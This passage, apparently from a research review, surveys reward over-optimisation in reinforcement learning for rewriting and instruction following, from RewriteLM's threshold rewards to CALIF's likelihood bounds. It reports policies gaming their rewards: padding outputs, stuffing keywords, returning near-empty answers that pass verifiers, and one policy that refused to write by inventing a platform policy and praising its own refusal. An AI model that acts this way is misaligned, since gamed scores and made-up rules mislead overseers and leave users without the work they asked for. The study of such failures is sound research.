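The rating scale is poorly suited to detecting padding because no criterion covers concision. Under Shu and colleagues' guidelines, an output gets the full score of 2 for coherence if it is mostly easy to read, and for fluency even with one or two errors. A wordy but grammatical text that repeats its source accurately could therefore score 2 on every criterion except instruction success. The scale also could not show any improvement in coherence or fluency over the SFT model, which already had perfect scores for both, slightly above those of the human writers.

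The sample also has few examples of the requests where the length problem is most serious. Shortening requests make up 6% of the benchmark, so about five of the 80 examples would be of this type, and about five more would ask for a paraphrase. About 25 would be mixed requests on other texts, where SARI fell. Shu and colleagues do not break the ratings down by type.

### One endpoint for each reward

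The evidence that threshold labels made outputs longer is fairly strong, because outputs grew longer for most types of request and the general-reward policy serves as a control. The evidence that the extra length made the writing worse is weaker. It comes mainly from one group of mixed requests and a fluency test without that control, and the human ratings mildly suggest the opposite.

RewriteLM reports only one finished policy for each reward, so its results cannot show over-optimisation directly. Quality could have peaked earlier in training, or could still have been rising when training stopped. The paper also publishes only one run for each result, so readers cannot tell how much scores vary by chance, and it does not give the weight of any KL penalty.

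The results also do not separate the gap between text quality and the threshold rule from the gap between the rule and the reward model, because Shu and colleagues do not report the reward model's scores on the final outputs or the share of those outputs that pass the rule.

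## August 2023 to March 2025: three later reward designs for rewriting

After RewriteLM, Google teams tried three other reward designs for rewriting. The first rewarded the policy directly for entailment, length and amount of change. The second used a language model's judgments, and the third scored each quality separately. For comparison, the third team also trained a model on a threshold reward, which is the closest thing to a replication of RewriteLM.

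### A weighted sum in place of a reward model

Zhu and colleagues wanted a rewriter small enough to run on a phone. They used PaLM 2-XXS, which is more than 20 times smaller than RewriteLM's PaLM 2-S, and tested it on a new benchmark of 1,035 text messages averaging ten words. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on this reward:

reward = a · forward + b · reverse + c · length ratio + d · edit ratio − repetition penalty

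"Forward" and "reverse" are the entailment scores. A large language model sorts the training instructions into five types, each with its own weights, so the system does not depend on keywords.

| Request | Forward (a) | Reverse (b) | Length ratio (c) | Edit ratio (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make more formal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Paraphrase | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shorten | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
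| Elaborate | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Proofread | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The repetition penalty is a fixed amount that applies if any run of n words occurs too often. For proofreading, an extra condition keeps the length ratio close to 1.

Dropping the learned model removes the gap between the rule and the model trained on it. The formula also has no cut-offs for entailment or edits, so a good rewrite that changes few words still earns most of the reward. But the formula is a sum with no maximum, unlike an exact threshold reward.

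The risk is greatest for elaboration. Suppose the model keeps the source and adds new text of the same length. The length ratio and the edit ratio each rise by 1, which adds 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 to the reward. The two entailment scores together add at most 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4. The table applies the weights to made-up cases, with every entailment score set to 0 or 1.

| Output for a request to elaborate | Length ratio | Edit ratio | Forward | Reverse | Reward |
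|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Source with faithful additions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Source with more faithful additions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Source with invented details | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Unrelated text | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

At equal length, faithful text always scores higher than invented text. Inventing details raises the policy's score only if it has run out of faithful things to write, but that happens quickly with a ten-word message. If the rewrite keeps the source's content, invented details lower the score by at most 0.4, while extra text half as long as the source raises it by 0.45.

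The 0.9 figure follows from the stated definition of the edit ratio. Human elaborations in the benchmark are 3.1 times as long as their sources, so their edit ratios should average at least 2.1, but the reported average is 0.15. RewriteLM's results contain the same kind of discrepancy. If the reward instead measured the edit ratio in the same unit as the benchmark figures, each extra stretch of text as long as the source would add a little over 0.5 to the reward, nearly all from the length term.

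The weights for shortening favour cutting. For the ten-word sentence about the engineers who finished the bridge two months before the deadline, the eight-word rewrite ending in "two months early" earns 1.40 with perfect entailment scores. "They finished" has a length ratio of 0.2 and an edit ratio of 0.9, so it earns 1.32 even with a reverse entailment score of zero. An unchanged copy earns 1.20. A small error in the classifier's scores could put the two-word version first.

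Results from *RLDE*, the document-editing system with penalties for lost meaning and length, suggest how much such a bias can matter. Its main reward is for readability, predictability and grammar, and deleting text is an easy way to make a document more readable. The system preserved 93% of the meaning with the penalties and 62% without them. Human raters gave the full system 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

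### What the weighted sum achieved

Zhu and colleagues' results contain no sign of either failure. The table compares their model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | SFT model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Reverse entailment | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Edit ratio | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| SARI | 46.23 | 47.14 |
| BLEU | 27.78 | 30.50 |
| Updated-ROUGE | 51.84 | 54.97 |

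The entailment gains were expected because the reward includes both entailment scores. The gains in SARI, BLEU and Updated-ROUGE are better evidence because the reward uses none of them, and widespread padding should have lowered BLEU. The edit ratio fell slightly, even though the reward favours a higher ratio for four of the five request types. On JFLEG, the set of ungrammatical exam sentences, SARI rose from 58.4 to 61.1, while RewriteLM's score had dropped by two points.

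These results are good evidence that a reward made of simple measurements can improve rewriting. They do not show that removing the reward model caused the improvement, because Zhu and colleagues did not train the same model with a learned reward. The paper also reports no output lengths by request type and no human ratings. Elaborations make up only a fifth of the benchmark, and their references are long, so some padding in the model's elaborations could go unnoticed.

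Zhu and colleagues also inspected outputs by hand and found that edit ratios above 0.2 often came from invented content. Their comparison models fit this pattern. For example, Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an edit ratio of 1.27 and a forward entailment score of only 0.46. Yet the reward formula adds 0.4 points for each unit of edit ratio, with no upper limit. A limit of 0.2 would not have worked for every request, because human rewrites for formality average 0.26 in this benchmark.

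The repetition penalty catches three pasted copies of the source, which RewriteLM's printed rule would accept, but it does not catch the same point repeated in different words. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a system trained to write very long texts, penalised both repeated word sequences and overlapping sentences. Its policy still sometimes met the length requirement with slightly altered copies of earlier passages.

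### Proofread: a language model checks the result

None of these measurements can establish whether a correction is right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Proofread*, described a feature of Google's phone keyboard that corrects a whole sentence or paragraph with one tap. Its reward came from a language model instead. They tested two versions:

- With the global reward, the language model sees a few examples and decides whether an output is a good correction of the garbled input.
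- With the direct reward, it checks the output for grammatical errors and compares its meaning with that of a reference correction. The reward combines the two results.

The main evaluation uses the same two checks, so an output counts as good if it has no grammatical error and means the same as the reference. The table gives percentages of outputs on a test set labelled by people.

| Model | Good | Grammatical error | Different meaning | Exact match with reference |
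|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 84.68 | 9.68 | 10.60 | 39.16 |
| Global reward | 85.24 | 6.80 | 11.12 | 35.92 |
| Direct reward | 85.56 | 5.68 | 11.52 | 32.20 |
| Direct reward, larger KL penalty | 84.76 | 8.88 | 10.96 | 39.08 |

The direct reward reduced the number of outputs with grammatical errors by two fifths, but the share of outputs that changed the meaning rose slightly, even though the reward included a check for this. The overall gain was less than one percentage point.

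An output fails if it is ungrammatical or has the wrong meaning, so the share with both faults can be calculated from the published percentages by subtraction. The share of outputs that were grammatical but had the wrong meaning rose from 5.6% to 8.8%. Most of that rise could come from outputs that already had the wrong meaning and lost their grammatical errors. Even so, users may find a wrong meaning harder to notice in a fluent sentence than in a clumsy one.

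Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that meaning is more subjective and complex than grammar, so it is harder to optimise. Some of the errors may also be unavoidable. One of their training inputs contains "hey si", and the accepted corrections are "Hey sir" and "Hey sister". A model can produce a grammatical sentence from such an input even if the input doesn't show which word the user meant.

A larger KL penalty reversed most of the changes. Exact matches returned to 39.08%, but the grammatical errors also came back, and the share of good outputs ended only 0.08 points above the SFT model's. These figures fit Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a KL penalty acts much like stopping training early. The fall in exact matches without the larger penalty doesn't necessarily mean the corrections got worse, because a sentence can have several good corrections. However, exact matching was the only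 measure independent of the language model's checks, and it did not support the gain.

### Dr Genré: separate scores for separate qualities

Li, Nham and colleagues (2025), in *Dr Genré*, trained one model for three kinds of rewriting. It corrects factual errors, changes style and edits emails on request. Like RewriteLM, it is based on PaLM 2-S, and Lei Shu, the first author of the RewriteLM paper, is one of its authors. They identified three qualities of a good rewrite and gave each its own reward:

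- Agreement means following the instruction.
- Coherence means that the rewritten text does not contradict itself. If a correction changes someone's birth date, for example, their stated age may have to change too.
- Conciseness means leaving alone whatever does not need to change.

Agreement and coherence each have a learned reward model. The researchers sampled ten outputs per prompt from the SFT model, had a larger language model score them, and paired the highest-scoring output with the lowest. They then trained the reward models on these pairs with the usual pairwise loss. Because the scores are graded, a pair can contain two texts that would both pass a threshold rule. The conciseness reward is a simple edit-distance measure, so larger changes now lower an output's reward instead of raising it.

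The final reward is a weighted sum, with a KL penalty against the SFT model. For style changes, the weights are 3/9 for agreement, 4/9 for coherence and 2/9 for conciseness. For email editing, the weight for agreement is higher (9/16) because the instructions are more detailed.

### The threshold reward retested

For comparison, Li and colleagues included RL-CoComposer, a model they attribute to Shu and colleagues. Its reward is 0 or 1, depending on edit ratio, entailment and length. The table gives results on RewriteLM's benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Ultra, a language model, scored agreement and coherence.

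| Model | Average length | Forward entailment | Reverse entailment | Agreement | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all three tasks | 102 | 0.891 | 0.872 | 0.916 | 0.684 |
| SFT on style changes only | 106 | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.952 | 0.672 |
| RL-CoComposer | 181 | 0.926 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.648 |
| Dr Genré | 101 | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.683 |

RL-CoComposer's outputs are 77% longer than those of the SFT model trained on all three tasks. They have the highest entailment scores in the table and the lowest scores for agreement and coherence. The measures inside the threshold reward improved while those outside it got worse, as one would expect from over-optimisation. This is stronger evidence of it than the original RewriteLM results, in which human ratings rose slightly.

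The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the drops. Agreement fell by 0.012 and coherence by 0.036. If each score were a yes or no for each of the benchmark's 1,629 requests, chance alone would fairly often produce a drop of 0.012, but rarely one of 0.036. However, longer texts have more room for contradictions, so part of the fall in coherence may come directly from the extra length.

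The size of the drop also depends on which model RL-CoComposer started from, which Li and colleagues do not report. If it started from a model trained only on style changes, its agreement score fell by about 0.048, four times as much.

They describe the reward in one sentence, without giving its cut-offs or saying whether the policy received the 0 or 1 directly or through a reward model trained on threshold labels. The added length could therefore come from the rule itself, which rewards heavily changed text, or from a reward model that kept giving higher scores for changes beyond the cut-off. The retest makes it more likely that threshold rewards lead to padding, but it does not show which of these was the cause.

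The evaluation used no human ratings, and the model judge may be biased. Model judges commonly favour longer answers, but here the longest outputs scored lowest. Neither the SFT model nor RL-CoComposer was trained on judgements of agreement or coherence, so neither had a built-in advantage on those scores.

Dr Genré did have that advantage, because its reward models had learned to predict very similar judgements. Its higher agreement score is therefore weaker evidence of better writing. On the style task, its coherence and entailment scores hardly differ from the SFT model's, so the main gain there is in following instructions, with no increase in length. The other tasks gave mixed results:

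| Task | Model | Agreement | Coherence | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | SFT | 0.795 | 0.540 | 348 |
| Correcting facts | Dr Genré | 0.788 | 0.640 | 365 |
| Editing emails | SFT | 0.931 | 0.847 | 114 |
| Editing emails | Dr Genré | 0.965 | 0.867 | 119 |

A simple program that pasted each correction into the text had the highest agreement score for correcting facts, 0.924, but a coherence score of only 0.412. This supports scoring agreement and coherence separately, since the program would have ranked first on agreement alone.

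Li and colleagues also had a language model compare pairs of emails, one from Dr Genré and one from the SFT model. When Dr Genré's email came second, the judge's average confidence was 0.435 for Dr Genré and 0.097 for the SFT model. When it came first, the figures were 0.258 and 0.206. Dr Genré scored higher in both orders, but its lead was much smaller when its email came first.

In the published example, the user asks for a more enthusiastic email with phrases such as "We nailed it!" The SFT model's version includes the requested phrases and achievements, and scores 0.7. Dr Genré's version is longer, adds "We are truly unstoppable" and "Celebrate with me!", and scores 0.9. The judge praised "Celebrate with me!" Some readers would too, but a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add a flourish to every email.

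### How policies game model judges

Work from 2025 and 2026 on other writing tasks shows that this can happen. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared two rewards for creative writing. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model wrote responses with an average length of 1,872, of which 417 was unnecessary explanation or praise of its own work. With a reward model that writes out its judgements, the figures were 1,292 and 58. In *LongWriter-Zero*, the writing reward model favoured sophisticated-sounding terms, and the policy inserted them where they added nothing.

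Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built such preferences into their judge. It scored answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, a policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus.

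The policies took between 68 and 478 training steps to start exploiting the bonus. On each of the two datasets, they started sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training, though this pattern is tentative because there were only six runs. If it holds, a policy trained to rewrite text would probably discover a judge's preference for length early, because a good elaboration is longer than its source.

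A stronger judge considerably reduces reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions with a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with three stronger models. When the training judge newly marked a criterion as satisfied, they recorded whether all three checkers rejected it. On medical questions, the share rejected by all three rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

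### What the rubric leaves out

The same experiment separated a judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric itself, which resembles the distinction between the rule-to-model gap and the quality-to-rule gap. Even with the strong judge in training, the checkers preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

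On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while conciseness had fallen by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content only 8.6%. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain a policy with rebalanced rubrics. RewriteLM's threshold rule similarly penalises missing content but not faithful padding.

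Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that no single shortcut earned a reward every time. When they trained on science questions with the full rubric, the score given by a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak by the end of training. Leaving out about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. The method slows over-optimisation, but it cannot add a criterion that the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, which more directly addresses the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

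### When the evaluator is fooled as well

Mahmoud et al. and Yang et al. both relied on stronger models to detect gaming. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu et al. (2026) found a case where a stronger model fails to detect it. They repeated the gold-model experiment with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The gold judge labelled training data for smaller judges, which then supplied the reward for policies.

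Judges that gave an immediate score led to severe over-optimisation at every size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed it and raised the peak. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge a rubric for each prompt prevented it.

The gold judge's scores kept rising for policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning. This suggested that these judges had solved the problem, but the researchers found that one of the policies was refusing to write. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that platform policy prohibited writing text, made up a policy to that effect, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected.

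The gold judge still gave such answers high scores after Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against them. The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Both judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the policy had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the gold judge, and nobody could have detected the trick from the scores alone.

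## July 2025 to October 2026: the same problem with constraints checked by programs

The retest of the threshold reward could not separate the effect of the rule from that of a reward model trained on its labels. Research on instruction following comes closer to separating them because it uses no learned model of the rule. Requests often include constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, a keyword or a format. Researchers train models to meet these constraints by running a checking program, called a verifier, on each output and using its result as the reward. This is an exact rule reward, so any fall in quality must come from the tests or from the way the policy learns to pass them.

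The parallel with rewriting is imperfect because a minimum edit ratio is only a proxy for good editing, while a user who asks for fewer than 100 words presumably wants fewer than 100 words. A higher constraint score therefore has some value in itself, and the harm comes from whatever gets worse in order to reach it.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, gives an early example of this harm. It includes conversations from a model trained with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) on constraints checked by programs, and describes the output as lacking meaningful content. When a request about the length of a pen required the word "timberlike", the model replied that a pen's material "might be timberlike due to its resemblance to wooden materials".

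### IFBench and training on constraints

IFEval, the usual test of this skill, has only 25 types of constraint, and even some models with 2 billion parameters score over 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to those 25 types. They built IFBench, a set of 300 requests with 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50%.

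They also trained models on the IFEval constraints and 29 other types that are not in IFBench. The reward adds up points for each constraint an output meets. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges answers to general requests. The last column gives results after adding the remedy described below.

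| Measure | Before training | Constraint reward | Constraint reward plus reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training with the constraint reward improved scores on constraints that were not used in training, most of all on those about individual words (from 7.0 to 48.1). But the AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, while scores for maths, knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 2.3 points. When GPT-4.1 rated how well each answer dealt with the request, ignoring the constraint, it rated the model from before training higher. In an extreme case, the prompt was a maths problem about a flower shop, with a minimum of 972 words and a list of words to include. The published output repeats "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold type without attempting the problem.

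To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general-purpose reward model. An output that meets at least one constraint gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above 7, roughly that model's average score, and loses 0.5 otherwise. With a single constraint worth 1 point, an answer that meets it gets 2 points if it scores above 7 and 0.5 if it doesn't, while an answer that fails it gets 0. The cut-off also limits over-optimisation of the reward model, because a score of 20 adds no more than a score of 8.

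The combined reward recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval, but the model kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model as "slightly lower" on instruction following, which understates the loss. They report results for the combined reward after 1,100 steps but give no constraint-only result at the same step, so part of the difference could come from the amount of training.

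Pyatkin and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles training on threshold labels. They collected answers from five models, paired an answer that met every constraint with one that failed at least one, and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the better text without a separate reward model. Starting from the same model and prompts, DPO training reached 79.7 on IFEval and 29.3 on IFBench, compared with 89.7 and 30.6 for training on the direct reward. They did not compare the quality of the two models' answers, so it is unknown which method harms quality more.

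### Adding checks that a program cannot make

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check style and content. The reward is the average of the two results, each 0 or 1. In a preliminary test, each method had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. Code was right for 61% of pairs that differed on a countable constraint and 13% of those that differed on style or content. QwQ-32B was right for 32% and 48% respectively, so neither method could replace the other.

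Training with both checks raised one model's IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. Pyatkin and colleagues found a fall in AlpacaEval 2 score, but their model started much higher, at 33.5. A second model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. Peng and colleagues also trained a version with code checks alone, which followed instructions less well. They do not report its AlpacaEval score, so their results do not establish that the checks made by a model protected general quality.

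In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models first on preferences about style and content, then on exact rule rewards. Scores on MT-Bench, a judged test of conversation, rose from 7.4 to 7.5 for one model and from 6.3 to 7.1 for another. They conclude that the rule rewards did not damage quality. However, these scores compare the original models with the result of both stages, so a gain in the first stage could hide a loss in the second. MT-Bench also consists of ordinary conversations, so a model that gives near-empty answers only to constrained requests could still score well.

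*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) rewards an output only if it passes the tests and a language model judges that it does what the user wanted. Without the second check, a model asked for a blog title inside double angle brackets could pass by returning the placeholder "<<title>>". On requests designed to elicit such shortcuts, the second check reduced their rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

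### Full marks for near-empty answers

The most thorough study, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), measured quality on the constrained requests themselves. Language models rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it met the request, ignoring the constraints, which verifiers checked.

Yoon and colleagues first tested frontier models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 for quality when the request had no constraint. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the verifier but scored 2.00. Among the models they tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to write worse answers, although all the models they tested without constraints answered well. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation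 service, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone.

Comparing different companies' models cannot isolate the cause. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three matched pairs, the later version met more constraints and wrote worse answers. But this training stage also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward is not the only possible cause.

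Yoon and colleagues therefore ran their own training with only constraint rewards, on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They trained two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), each with and without reasoning before the answer, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Across these five set-ups, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. Judged quality fell in every set-up, and its average dropped from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

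Quality fell even when the original model's answer already met the constraint. The average drop was 1.26 points where both the original and trained models passed the verifier, and 2.05 points where only the trained model passed. In one published example, the user asks for an explanation of a Python function that uses no word more than five times. The original model's short explanation met the constraint and scored 7. The trained model answered only "config", which scored 1.

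### What the constraint reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the loss with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. Then:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer to a constrained request is the one that maximises:

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term concerns whether the answer meets the constraints, which the verifiers check. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which the constraint reward leaves out. "Config" meets the constraint but is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation. The later OLMo 3 versions fit this account, since their answers had become less probable given the request alone.

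The formula does not fully solve the problem of near-empty answers, because it uses the probability of the whole text, which shrinks with every added token. A one-token answer with a probability of one in a million has a log-probability of −13.8. A good 100-token answer might average −1 per token, totalling −100, so the formula would score the one-token answer higher. Yoon and colleagues instead use the average per token, which ranks the 100-token answer higher. The average is a sensible measure, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule.

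Rewarding a high average, the obvious remedy, taught the smallest model without reasoning to repeat itself. The bonus was worth up to 0.1 points and went to any output that met at least one constraint. Repetition raised the average because a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it recurs. Average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%. Quality fell to 1.91, below the result with no bonus.

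### CALIF: a target range for likelihood

Their method, CALIF, rewards answers whose average log-probability lies within a range and stops rewarding them above it. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The original model then scores both as replies to the request alone. The first score sets the lower bound and the second sets the upper bound. During training, the reward depends on where an output's average falls:

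- Below the lower bound, the output earns the ordinary constraint reward.
- Between the bounds, it earns a further 0.1 points if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the upper bound, it earns nothing, even if it meets every constraint.

If the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, no output can earn the bonus, and the reward is still zero above the upper bound. Here are some invented outputs for a request with one constraint and bounds of −1.8 and −1.2:

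| Output | Average log-probability | Meets constraint | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer | −6.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| Full answer | −1.5 | yes | 1.1 |
| Full answer | −1.5 | no | 0 |
| Repetitive answer | −0.6 | yes | 0 |

The one-word answer still earns 1.0 of a possible 1.1 points. The bonus probably has much effect despite this because standard GRPO divides each output's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all eight outputs in a group pass and four earn the bonus, the scaled differences are +1 for those four and −1 for the rest, exactly as if four had passed and four had failed. This would also explain why quality held up at every bonus size tested, from 0.001 to 1.

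Averaged over the five set-ups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting value. It achieved 43% of the plain constraint reward's gain without the loss of quality. In 1,500 comparisons, a language model preferred CALIF's answer 1,065 times and the other answer 222 times, and the rest were ties. On three other benchmarks, which score answers against written criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 measurements, while the plain reward did so in 14.

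The ablations, again on the smallest model without reasoning, confirm that both bounds matter.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
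| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The upper bound may also do harm. If a constraint hardly changes the answer, the original model's ordinary answers will exceed a bound set by another of its answers about half the time. Those answers then get no reward, even when they satisfy the constraint. When Yoon and colleagues estimated the bounds from eight answers each and widened the range, constraint satisfaction rose to 30.67 with quality unchanged. The difference is about six requests in 300, so this is only weak evidence.

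They also replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus for answers that a 30-billion-parameter judge scored above its average. Quality scores were higher than CALIF's on both models tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but the share of constraints met was two to three percentage points lower. The judge used the same scoring instructions as the final evaluation, so the quality comparison favours the judge-based bonus. CALIF takes less compute because it doesn't need a judge.

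Every quality score in the study comes from a language model, and the scoring instructions mention depth and creativity, so some short but adequate answers may have scored too low. The scores also made no allowance for the constraint, although some constraints make a good answer harder to write. Where the original model failed the constraint and CALIF's model met it, quality fell by only 0.28 points. This suggests that meeting a constraint causes little unavoidable loss of quality, at least for the constraints CALIF learned to meet. The method assumes that the original model already answers the request well.

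### Why quality fell without a learned reward model

These results test the reassuring argument about exact rule rewards. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives, implies that outputs that pass every test should keep their original proportions. Quality still fell sharply, and there are three plausible explanations.

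One explanation is that most passing outputs were poor to begin with. A policy that keeps their relative proportions will then write mostly poor answers, as in the earlier example of an SFT model that often writes padded copies. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related point that, with weak regularisation and equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to concentrate. Yoon and colleagues found that quality dropped most on constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the original models to satisfy. Answers to these also became much shorter. This fits the explanation but does not test it, because they did not report how good the original models' passing answers were on those constraints.

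Yoon and colleagues tested whether a weak KL penalty explained the loss of quality. Their main runs used β = 0.001, and they tried values up to 0.05 on the smallest model. At 0.05, quality returned to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was only 23.00, up from 22.22. A stronger penalty therefore protects quality mainly by limiting how much the model learns, much like the early stopping that Gao and colleagues described.

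In theory, if passing earns one point more than failing, the best policy multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). At β = 0.05, this factor is about 485 million, which would raise a one-in-a-million chance of passing to 99.8%. The best policies for β = 0.05 and β = 0.001 should therefore be almost identical, but the trained policies scored 23.00 and 41.44.

That discrepancy supports the remaining explanation, that training does not reach the theoretical optimum, as do the results on requests that both the original and the trained model passed. If passing outputs keep their proportions, the average quality of passing answers to a given request should not change at any β, but it fell by 1.26 points. This test is indirect because the theory describes the training prompts, while IFBench uses constraints that the models had not trained on.

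In a more controlled experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it would pass. The model started from examples split equally between correct answers and wrong answers that pass. If training had preserved this split, about half of the model's passing answers would have been correct. After training, 99.4% of all its answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment does not refute the formula, because their theory has no KL penalty, but it shows how far an exact reward can shift the balance among passing outputs.

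The effect of training also depended on the share of passing outputs that were wrong at the start. In a simpler simulated task, correctness rose throughout training when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%. The effect on a rewriting system may likewise depend on how often it initially passes by padding.

Training may miss the optimum partly because of how developers implement the KL penalty. GRPO usually adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives a biased gradient, so the training does not optimise the intended objective. With one common estimator, the expected gradient of the penalty is zero, as if there were no penalty. Yoon and colleagues also put the penalty in the loss, but did not test whether this contributed to the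 fall in quality.

A fairly simple experiment could show whether the constraint or the training is causing poor outputs that pass. Developers could sample answers from the original model until one passes, then have readers compare those answers with the trained policy's. The constraint would be at fault if both sets were equally poor, and the training would be if the sampled answers were clearly better. Bhatnagar (2026) made a similar comparison for image models in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*. For most prompts, people found a correct image among the original model's first three about as often as they judged a single image from the trained model correct. For prompts about the position of objects, they found a correct one among the original model's first eight only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. The comparison would be easier with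 text constraints, because the verifier can pick out the passing answers.

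## 2024 to 2026: tests for a gamed score, and penalties against it

Researchers found most of the failures described so far only after training. Since 2024, they have developed tests that can give an earlier warning. Some examine the reward model before a policy trains on it. Others track the policy's scores during training.

### Measuring what one attribute adds to the score

To find out whether a reward model favours long text, a developer needs to know how the score changes when length changes and everything else stays the same. Comparing the average scores of long and short outputs does not isolate the effect of length if the long outputs also differ in other ways, for instance because careful writers tend to write more. The correlation of 0.72 between score and length that Singhal and colleagues found has the same weakness.

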